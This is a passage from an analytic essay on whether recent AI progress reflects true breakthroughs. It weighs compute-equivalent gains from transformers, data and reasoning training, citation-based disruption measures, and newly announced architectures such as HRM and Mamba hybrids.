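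Both figures are correct, and neither involves a new invention. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of progress in methods means little without a stated older method to compare against. Even if the gain over LSTMs were certain to keep rising, that wouldn't guarantee any improvement on today's methods.

Judgments about breakthroughs depend heavily on the comparison date. If the baseline is an LSTM, the transformer contributes more than everything that followed. If the baseline is a 2019 model such as GPT-2, which was already a transformer, the transformer's contribution isn't counted, and any gains since then must come from smaller design changes, better data or later stages of training. A claim that methods improve threefold a year can't support a recent breakthrough unless the baseline is also recent.

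### Weak points in the extrapolation

The experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP or less, so the 2023 figures, which are for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Ho called a similar extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper "heroic". Over that range, small inaccuracies in the exponents make a big difference. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, while holding the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain was 485 in one case and 35,860 in the other. When they didn't hold that point fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

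The transformer and the rebalancing together still accounted for most of the gain in all of these cases. Their share is therefore more reliable than the total, and the figure of 3,360 deserves little weight by itself.

These results all come from one kind of LSTM, with a single layer. That was a sensible choice, since a two-layer version did worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Earlier practice recommended dropout, yet turning it off cut the error of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If someone found equally good settings for larger LSTMs, the LSTM curve might be steeper and the transformer's advantage much smaller. The test could also understate that advantage, because the networks read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers may gain more on longer passages.

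The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks is also doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. The estimates are 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Using 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. It would also make mixture-of-experts, supposedly a constant improvement, the third large one. However, the better designs behind those figures may date partly from after 2023, outside the period.

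The experiments also used the same dataset throughout and stopped at pretraining, so they couldn't detect any contribution from better data or from reasoning training.

### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued from experience in the field that few recent changes to algorithms had much effect, and that better data had mattered far more than most of them. He made exceptions for reasoning training and for a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, but noted that both depend heavily on their datasets.

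Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by picking one openly published model design and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models that combined designs and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for useful pages.

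Prediction error can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total. As with Gundlach's components, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain implied by 12.0 × 3.7.

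The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The transformer was already in use by 2019, so Patel and Han compare data only with later refinements, which they too find modest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, reports that the original experiments imply a gain of 2.85 between 2019 and 2023, not far from Patel and Han's 3.7 over a slightly longer period.

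The main disagreement is over data, where Gundlach and colleagues allow a factor of at most 3. Part of the difference probably comes from the benchmarks. Training on The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, led to worse scores than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Filtering text until it resembles the test would look like a big gain on this measure. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that better text contributes only a two- to fourfold gain if the amount of text stays the same. It attributes much of GPT-2's inefficiency to OpenAI training the model on the same text many times.

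Patel and Han also warn that their result may not hold for large models. A small network can't learn much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute increased, until training on all the text worked best. If so, the gain from data curation shrinks with compute while the transformer's grows. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would then overstate the relative importance of data, both by exaggerating the benefit of curation and by missing improvements whose benefits appear with more compute.

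Even so, data plausibly explains at least some of what the scaling curves leave out. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than an advantage that depends on ever more compute.

### How much compute reasoning training was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, the answer was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point.

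Other benchmarks, and a similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models, gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so hardly any of the gain came from using more compute in training.

A reasoning model also spends far more compute on every answer. The newer Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on. Ho and Berg compared its scores with and without extended thinking, and they attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the two effects multiply, the tenfold gain splits into roughly a factor of three for each. The factor of three is therefore the better measure of what the training method contributed. The tenfold figure is also defensible, because a model without the training would probably have made much poorer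 use of the extra time.

The estimate has other problems. It assumes the researchers have paired each reasoning model with the right predecessor, which the companies haven't confirmed. The benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, the kind that reasoning training rewards. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little. For very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run is impossible because there isn't enough text in the world.

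Ho and Berg say the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the transformer's. The estimate of ten is larger than Ho's earlier figure of 7.2 for the transformer but much smaller than Gundlach's 77 or 352. These figures can only be compared loosely, because the transformer figures are for predicting text and the reasoning figure is for answering questions. No one knows whether the value of reasoning training grows with compute, but it probably does to some extent, since a model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. If so, ten describes the models of 2024 and early 2025 and could be too low for later ones.

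### Rare large changes and many small ones

The evidence favours one large change in the architecture of language models between 2012 and 2023, one moderate change and many small ones. The transformer is the only candidate whose gain anyone estimates to be a factor in the hundreds. That is good support for treating it as more than a refinement, and it shows that larger compute budgets don't explain everything, though they explain a good deal. At the budgets of the small experiments, the transformer would give an eightfold gain, and the gain reached the hundreds only because spending on compute grew. The 72% is the combined share of the transformer and the extra compute, and there's no obviously right way to divide it between them.

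Small changes can add up to a large gain. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible, using the same data. Most record-setting entries improved only modestly on the one before. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that methods at this size improved by about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold. That is nearly five doublings, compared with eight and a half for the transformer at 2023 compute. For 2019 to 2023, the paper's data imply a 6.77-fold gain, while Gundlach's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain, so the experiments may have missed several useful inventions.

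Some of those records come from tricks that work only at one size of model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that optimisations for a particular setup always reach a limit. Engineers always have more of this work to do only because the hardware and models keep changing, so it needn't add up to exponential progress.

Small changes can also matter in a way that a compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture. Patel and Han think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, since signals can grow out of control, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow as models grow. A change that prevents one of these problems may look worthless in a small test. But without enough such changes, perhaps nobody could have trained a transformer at the scale where it is hundreds of times better than an LSTM.

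## Testing whether researchers abandoned the old methods

A method can be far more efficient than its predecessor and still not replace it, if most researchers never switch. Kuhn thought a revolution required replacement, and replacement is visible in publications. Researchers who used the old method either adopt the new one or stop appearing at the main conferences as others take their place. Later authors also stop citing the old work, because they no longer need it to explain their own.

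### How translation changed methods

Machine translation is an unusually clear case. In 2014 the leading programs were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up each one in a huge table of matching phrases (which Cristianini gives as an example of a shortcut), and used separate statistical models to choose among the possible translations and put them in order. Neural machine translation replaced all of these parts with one network that takes in the source sentence and produces the translation. Training on pairs of matched sentences adjusts all the network's weights together.

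The first neural translation systems to come close to phrase-based ones appeared in 2014. Google began moving its public translation service to a neural system in late 2016. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, their table of translation results compared it only with other neural networks, leaving out the phrase-based systems that had led the field about three years earlier.

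Researchers kept the collections of sentences paired with their translations and the automatic scores they had used to judge phrase-based systems. This case is easier to judge than many of Kuhn's because supporters of the old and new methods accepted the same test.

Translation researchers then changed methods again, from recurrent networks to transformers. The first change brought deep learning into a subfield that had mostly done without it, while the second happened entirely within deep learning. Researchers stopped building the old systems both times, so a test for abandonment would give much the same result for each. The test can show that one method replaced another, but judging how deep the change was still requires looking at the methods themselves.

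### Who adapted and who left

Bao and colleagues looked for displacement of the old methods across machine learning as a whole. They collected 22,651 papers from 2003 to 2022 at NeurIPS and ICML, the field's two long-established leading conferences, and 5,163 papers from ICLR, which LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning. They also followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML at least once between 2003 and 2012. The study treats 2013 as the first year of the shift because Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet at NeurIPS in December 2012.

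The topics covered at the conferences changed a lot. Bao and colleagues extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and compared how often each of ICLR's topics came up there and at the two older conferences. The gap narrowed over the decade, and the 50 topics that had been most specific to ICLR became more common at the other two. Reviewers may have started to prefer deep learning, or the same people may have started submitting to all three conferences. The connection with the rise of deep learning was weaker in a much larger set of 579,973 machine-learning papers, so counting every paper would have shown a less dramatic shift than counting only those at these three conferences.

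To study individuals, Bao and colleagues scored how similar a researcher's new titles and abstracts were to their own earlier ones, from 0 to 100. This score, which they call persistence, averaged 41. After the shift, researchers published about 0.28 more papers at the two conferences in years when their persistence was ten points higher. But their papers from those years ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. Before 2013, persistence had no clear connection to citations.

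Researchers who had published a lot in the previous year changed direction less, as did those in large or long-standing teams. This could be rational, since the most productive people had the most output to lose. Most researchers moved only part of the way, and no distance was ideal. On average, the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the more their papers were cited and the fewer they published.

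The study gives less evidence about complete newcomers, who appear only as coauthors because everyone it follows had published by 2012. Right after 2013, the teams that got papers accepted were more experienced than before, presumably because some had already been working on deep learning. Over the next few years, a growing share of their coauthors were people they had never published with at these conferences. The study found no strong evidence that longer careers alone reduced researchers' influence, so the shift did not depend on an older generation retiring.

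The number of researchers in the analysis fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. This is at least partly because the group included only people who had published before 2013, some of them just once, and nobody could join later. Those who left tended to be junior and to have fewer papers and citations. Sticking closely to earlier topics before 2013 made no clear difference to whether someone left, so there isn't much evidence that the shift drove out people who were attached to the old methods.

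The persistence score also compares researchers with their own past work, not with deep learning. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and kept doing so could score as highly persistent, while someone who switched from one traditional statistical method to another would count as adapting. The citation penalty is also modest, and about a fifth of it came from the popularity of topics. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 persistent researchers with similar but more flexible ones, the difference in citations was about one percentile point and could easily have been due to chance. The change in what the conferences published therefore seems to be better evidence than the citation penalty that the old methods were displaced.

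The penalty was also slow to appear, staying close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then growing until 2022. Anyone who used it to judge AlexNet in 2015 would have found almost no effect, even though deep learning had already taken over image recognition.

### Measuring what later papers stop citing

The disruption index tries to measure replacement directly from citations. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017 for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. They wanted to distinguish inventions that make earlier ones obsolete from inventions that make them more useful, since a plain citation count treats the two alike. The index is

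*D* = (*I* − *J*) / (*I* + *J* + *K*)

where the three counts are of later papers:

- *I* is the number that cite the new work but none of the works in its reference list.
- *J* is the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its references.
- *K* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new work.

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means the work is disruptive, and a negative score means it is consolidating, or adds to what came before. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its predecessors, and 20 cite only the predecessors. Then *D* = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4, which would be a very high score.

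*K* is meant to lower the score of a work that most people ignored in favour of its predecessors. If *K* were 9,920 instead of 20, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.004. But Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, point out that a larger *K* raises negative scores. If 20 papers cite only the new work and 60 cite both it and its predecessors, the score is −0.4 when *K* is 20 and −0.004 when *K* is 9,920. The extra papers don't cite the new work, yet they make it look less consolidating. Some versions of the index therefore leave *K* out.

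The index matches experts' judgments fairly often. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, used an earlier survey in which 20 scholars named papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21, in the top 1% of all papers, while those named as consolidating averaged −0.011. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

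But a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted some seventy years earlier. His team's 1995 paper scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%. People who cite the experiment usually have good reason to cite the earlier work too.

### Scores for AI papers

Few scores have been published for AI's landmark papers, and they aren't very helpful. *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports results for several landmark papers on language processing, which it describes as small and mixed. Bahdanau and colleagues' paper introducing attention to translation scores as disruptive, while the paper on BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in 2018, scores as consolidating. The transformer paper has no clean record in OpenAlex, a large open database of publications, so its index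 can't be calculated reliably from that source.

AlexNet doesn't seem to have a widely reported score. Lin and colleagues have released scores for 49 million journal articles, but AlexNet first appeared at a conference. A journal reprinted it in 2017, which complicates scoring further because some people cite the reprint instead of the original.

One machine-learning paper in Lin and colleagues' survey, "Latent Dirichlet Allocation" (2003), does have a high score, 0.42. It presents a statistical method for finding the topics in a collection of texts. The method was influential, but few people would call it a bigger change than pretraining, which BERT helped to establish.

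Researchers can disagree with the index even about BERT, which has a negative score. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used a language model to judge whether papers were disruptive, and calibrated it with four examples. It labelled both the transformer paper and BERT as disruptive in these examples, and chose BERT because it moved language research towards pretraining and fine-tuning. The labels are the researchers' opinion rather than a measurement. But it's hard to see why a negative citation score should count for more than the fact that most language researchers stopped training a new network for every task.

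*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and found that average disruption scores rose sharply after 2010. Papers from purely industrial teams had an average score 42% higher than papers from purely academic teams. Average scores tend to be close to zero, though, so this may be a small difference in the index itself.

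Academic teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020, the typical academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the typical industrial one. The two results are compatible, because an unusual combination of ideas may attract no followers, while a company can displace an old method by making a familiar idea work much better. Liang and colleagues suggest that industrial teams often propose new network architectures that make earlier ones outdated. They also found that industrial teams cite one another more than expected. That habit alone could raise industry's disruption scores, if these teams cite a company's recent paper but not the academic work behind it.

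Industry looks worse when researchers' work is compared before and after they move from universities to companies. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, summarise a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that people's work became less disruptive after the move. Companies may hire people just after their best work, in which case their later work would be somewhat less disruptive wherever they went. A few industrial laboratories could also produce most of the disruptive papers while the typical recruit does more routine work.

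The trend over time depends on the measure as well:

| What researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to 646,100 AI papers | 1950–2019 | Disruption fell until 2014, then rose |
| Content of 665,000 papers by AI researchers | 1961–2023 | Disruption fell |
| AI patents | 1976–2020 | Disruption fell over the last two decades |

All three results come from Wu and colleagues' inventory. The first fits the shift to deep learning, as does the rise Liang and colleagues found after 2010. But AI also grew enormously in those years. If thousands of newcomers learned deep learning without reading earlier work, they would cite recent papers and omit the older ones, which would raise the index even if the recent papers changed nothing. The content-based measure should be less sensitive to this, and it shows no such rise.

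*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a guest post on a University of Hong Kong blog, covers 16,202 papers from four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. The average score on the index fell in 2021 and rose in 2023 and 2024. The rise is weak evidence for a new breakthrough, because the 2024 papers had little time to collect citations.

### The dispute over declining disruption

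The index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science was becoming less disruptive. They analyzed 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents. If they were right, a rising score for AI would be an exception to that trend.

Holst and colleagues objected that missing data had produced the decline. If a database contains none of a paper's references, no later paper can count towards *J* or *K*. The formula is then *I* / *I*, so the paper gets a perfect 1 once anyone cites it. Old records are more likely to lack references, so these false perfect scores would become rarer as record-keeping improved, and the average would fall even if science hadn't changed. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that their database listed with no references and found that 93 had some.

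Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that most of these errors were in their critics' database, not their own. Of the 48 papers that also appeared in the database they had used, 45 had their references recorded there. About 20% of the papers they could match from the critics' sample weren't research. The sample included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references. When Park and colleagues left out everything without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also pointed out that Holst and colleagues' own statistical model showed a significant decline.

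This is a good answer to the claim that missing references explain the whole decline, but it doesn't settle what the decline means. Petersen and colleagues object separately that reference lists have grown longer, so later papers are more likely to share a reference with the work they cite. Lin and colleagues reply that list length makes no difference after controlling for two other quantities, including the balance between *I* and *J*. But a longer list would lower the score mainly by moving papers from *I* to *J*, so controlling for that balance removes much of the effect they are looking for.

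Wu and colleagues' 2026 inventory lists 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline. These studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, and three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the 2023 paper. They even count Holst and colleagues' critique as evidence for the decline, because of its statistical model. The studies that use no citations are more independent. Researchers have found declines in car designs and Japanese woodblock prints, where missing references can't be the cause, although these are very different from scientific papers.

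Citation-based scores from different decades are hard to compare because the way people cite has changed. A difference in score between a 2017 AI conference paper and Watson and Crick's paper could partly reflect that change, not just the importance of the work. Comparing the 2017 paper with other AI papers from the same few years would avoid most of this problem.

### Why a breakthrough can get a low score

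Lin and colleagues argue that the index doesn't measure how innovative a paper is in itself. It measures how far the paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. They derive the approximation

*D* ≈ *d* / (1 + *b*)

Here *d* is (*I* − *J*) / (*I* + *J*), which shows whether people who cite the new work still cite its predecessors. The burden *b* is the number of citations to the work's most-cited reference divided by the number of citations to the work itself. One reference dominates because citations are so unequal. On average, the most-cited reference receives about 40% of all citations to the works on a paper's list. (An earlier step in the derivation has 2.5*b* instead of *b*, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

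If *d* is 0.5 and the new work has as many citations as its most-cited reference, the score is 0.25. If the new work has ten times as many, the score rises to about 0.45. But the median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper, which would reduce the score to 0.004. Only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference.

As further evidence, Lin and colleagues found that 52% of 49,077 highly disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% if fields were random. This comparison is weak evidence, since ordinary papers also mostly cite their own field. The algebra is more convincing, but it creates a problem when applied to the transformer. The transformer paper cites the LSTM, which the transformer was meant to replace, but it also cites residual connections and Adam, a popular method for choosing the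 size of training steps. The transformer uses both, and they are among the most-cited ideas in the field, so the paper's most-cited reference is probably something the transformer was never meant to displace. An image-recognition paper that uses residual connections and has nothing to do with language still adds to *K*.

Authors also cite old methods out of courtesy, or to explain what the new one improved on. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses the transformer to illustrate this. If a later paper cites both the transformer paper and the LSTM paper, the index counts it against disruption, even if its authors would never consider using an LSTM. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 60 papers that cite only the new work each add a sentence of history that cites a predecessor. The counts become 30, 50 and 20, and the score drops from 0.4 to −0.2,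 which changes the work from disruptive to consolidating even though nobody has changed methods.

The problem is worse for breakthroughs that add a step to an existing method. Training on human feedback and reasoning training both start from a pretrained model, so papers about them are likely to keep citing work on pretraining. Either method could change how every major laboratory builds its models and still get a negative score. The index is better suited to a change like the one in translation, where the new system made the old one unnecessary.

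Other measures avoid some of these problems. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* proposes a foundation index, which lets a work count as foundational even when later papers also cite its predecessors. Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* describes a measure that uses more of the citation network than a paper's closest neighbours. In tests on Nobel Prize-winning papers and milestones in physics, it identified them more consistently than the disruption index did. It may not work as well in AI, where researchers publish faster and mostly at conferences.

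None of these measures works well for recent research. Lin and colleagues say that a disruption score may need ten years or more to settle, because disruptive papers tend to gain recognition slowly. By that standard, AlexNet has had enough time, the transformer almost has, and a score for reasoning training won't mean much until the mid-2030s.

Counting words, as MIT Technology Review did with AI papers, gives an earlier signal, but people can use a new term without changing their methods. *Citations Are Late* tests this with a set of papers that mention attention or transformers but were not part of the field's shift to them. All of these papers used the new vocabulary, compared with only 26% of the papers that were part of the shift, so a word count ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The researchers chose the first group for its vocabulary, so word counts won't usually fail this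 badly.

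## Judging a newly announced successor

A disruption score can take ten years to settle, but people form an opinion of a new method within days. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, announced a small network loosely modelled on the brain, and posts about it on X were viewed more than four million times. Anyone deciding that summer whether the network mattered couldn't wait for citations, but the right experiments can settle a good deal within weeks.

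### Five checks, cheapest first

Each of these checks rules out an alternative explanation for an impressive score. They are listed roughly from quickest to slowest, so a weak claim should fail before anyone has waited years to see whether the method is adopted.

1. Compare the new method with a well-tuned transformer that has the same training compute and the same data. Matching the number of weights isn't enough, because a network that reuses its weights four times does about four times the work on each example. Tuning matters because developers usually spend longer adjusting their own method than its rival. Gwern, a writer who keeps a long list of proposed improvements to attention, cites a benchmark of modified transformers in which the gains were smaller than their inventors had reported, possibly for this reason.
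2. Remove the component that supposedly explains the result and leave everything else alone. Researchers call this an ablation. If the score barely moves, something else deserves the credit.
3. Get someone with no stake in the method to repeat the result, preferably on test problems the developers have never seen.
4. Repeat the comparison at several sizes, and look at whether the gap is growing or shrinking.
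5. Find out whether leading laboratories use the method in their main models. They have a lot to lose by switching, so their absence in the first year or two is weak evidence against it.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient's network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), is a good case because outsiders examined it quickly and published their numbers. It became famous for its results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

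Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported that HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which are both large language models. HRM had 27 million weights, no pretraining and only about 1,000 training examples. The team saw HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation".

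HRM has two modules, a fast one (L) and a slow one (H), and each is a small transformer. Let *x* be the puzzle, and let *z*_L and *z*_H be lists of numbers that hold the two modules' working states. One cycle is two fast updates and one slow one:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L + *z*_H + *x*), twice

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_L + *z*_H)

After two such cycles, HRM reads a proposed answer from *z*_H. An outer loop then feeds both states back in and repeats the procedure, up to 16 times. During training, the weights change after every pass. The team credited the hierarchy of fast and slow modules for HRM's results, and compared this hierarchy with regions of the mouse brain.

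The paper did include a transformer baseline, which scored less than half as much as HRM. But by the team's own description, HRM added both the hierarchy and a mechanism for deciding when to stop the outer loop, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then ran its own test of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with a claimed 41% on public ones. The nine-point drop was at the high end of normal variation. A network that had merely fitted the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less, so the result largely survived replication. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

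The explanation for the score held up much less well. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline, the transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more compute, which may account for some of the remaining difference. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives exact figures from ARC Prize's analysis for the first two rows below.

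| Part of HRM | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop, with training at every pass | 39% | 19% |
| Hierarchy of fast and slow modules | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Training on puzzles other than the test ones | 41% | 31% |

The hierarchy that gave HRM its name added about three points, while the loop around it added about twenty. The loop helped mostly during training. A network trained with 16 passes but tested with one scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, from 2018, already had this kind of loop and a rule for stopping it.

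HRM, in the last row of the table, trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it was later tested on, but not on the puzzles' answers. It saw one grid at a time with an identification number, never a puzzle's examples together, and had to learn which rule went with which number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training. A language model gets a new puzzle's examples in its prompt, so the two kinds of score measure rather different abilities. ARC Prize compares HRM to an earlier system by Liao and Gu that also trained on the test puzzles' examples and scored 21%.

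Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung, extended the analysis by building a simpler network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It replaces the two modules with one two-layer network and has 7 million weights. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The biggest improvement came from removing a shortcut in HRM, which runs backpropagation through only the last two of its six updates on the assumption that its states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they probably hadn't. On a set of very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 56.5% with a similar shortcut and 87.4% without it. Ren and Liu (2026) argue in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the same assumption explains why HRM can get a puzzle wrong when only one cell is missing.

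Repeatedly refining an answer does let very small networks solve some hard puzzles. That result isn't evidence for the hierarchy, and a puzzle-solver with 27 million weights gives little reason to expect a new way of building general systems.

### HRM moves to language

Sapient then ran a better test. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion weights on the same principle for about $1,500. They reported that it was competitive with ordinary models of 2 to 7 billion weights while using 96 to 432 times less training compute.

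That range compares HRM-Text with models whose developers trained them on trillions of tokens of general text. HRM-Text learned only from instructions paired with responses, which is close to the format of the benchmarks. It also counted errors only on the response, and let every word of the instruction attend to all the others. The team tested these training changes separately from the architecture, at equal compute. These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

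| Architecture | Ordinary training objective | New objective and attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | 40.6 | 53.2 |
| HRM, 1 billion weights | 43.7 | 60.7 |

The new training added 12.6 points to the transformer's score, while the new architecture added 3.1 points under ordinary training and 7.6 under the new training. In another experiment, a transformer with 3 billion weights scored 56.7 with the new training and about the same compute. Meta's Llama 3.2, also with 3 billion weights, scored 58.0 using nearly 150 times as much compute. A plain transformer therefore gets most of the advertised saving too, so the saving must come mainly from the choice of data and objective.

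The architecture still beat the larger transformer by four points, and by about nine on school mathematics problems. This is a better result than any in the original HRM paper because the compute was equal. However, the comparison comes from the developers, and Wang, Liu and colleagues have not tested HRM-Text above 1 billion weights. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the released model as a research checkpoint, not an assistant. Even complete success would only make it a new standard recipe, because it is a looped transformer trained by backpropagation.

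### State-space models and their hybrids

The strongest challenge to the ordinary transformer comes from networks that bring back recurrence. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, and the work of comparing all the tokens grows with the square of the length. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a state of fixed size:

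*h*ₜ = αₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, αₜ sets how much of the old state *h*ₜ₋₁ to keep, and γₜ*B*ₜ determines what to write to the new one. Because αₜ, γₜ and *B*ₜ all depend on the current token, the network can learn to keep a name and forget a comma. The LSTM also kept a fixed-size state, but this update is linear in *h*, so a GPU can process a whole training passage in parallel.

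*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version beats a transformer by an average of 2.2 points across language benchmarks, at 1.5 billion weights. But such models can't store everything because their state has a fixed size, and they are poor at copying and at finding an exact detail in a long text. Developers therefore mix recurrent and attention layers, usually three to one.

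In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI ran the best controlled test of a hybrid. They took the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that partly erases what it has stored under a key before writing something new there. They trained this model on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept most of the transformer's settings. The hybrid matched the transformer's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 (1/0.65) and 2.0 (1/0.51).

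The later results are harder to attribute to the hybrid design. After further training, the hybrid led in every broad subject area, but by then the team had also changed the batch size and some of the data. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led by 14.1 points, but by only 6.0 when it used the same technique for handling long texts as the transformer. More than half of the published gain therefore came with a change of technique.

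A twofold gain is useful, but it's similar to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for moving one rescaling step inside a transformer. Hybrids also save memory, which strengthens the case for them. At 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration would need 512 megabytes to store the text, compared with about 1 for the recurrent layer. The whole model saves less because it keeps some attention layers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that hybrids with the usual three-to-one mix use about a quarter of the memory at 128,000 tokens, as expected from keeping a quarter of the attention.

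Hybrids have also been adopted most widely. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers released models with up to 397 billion weights. The largest, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, has full attention in 15 of its 60 layers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their main models, so outsiders can't give a complete count of hybrids. Rodriguez observed in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (July 2026) that almost every frontier model still had a transformer somewhere inside it. A hybrid fits that description, which makes it hard to settle whether the transformer has lost its place, a question on which the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a public bet.

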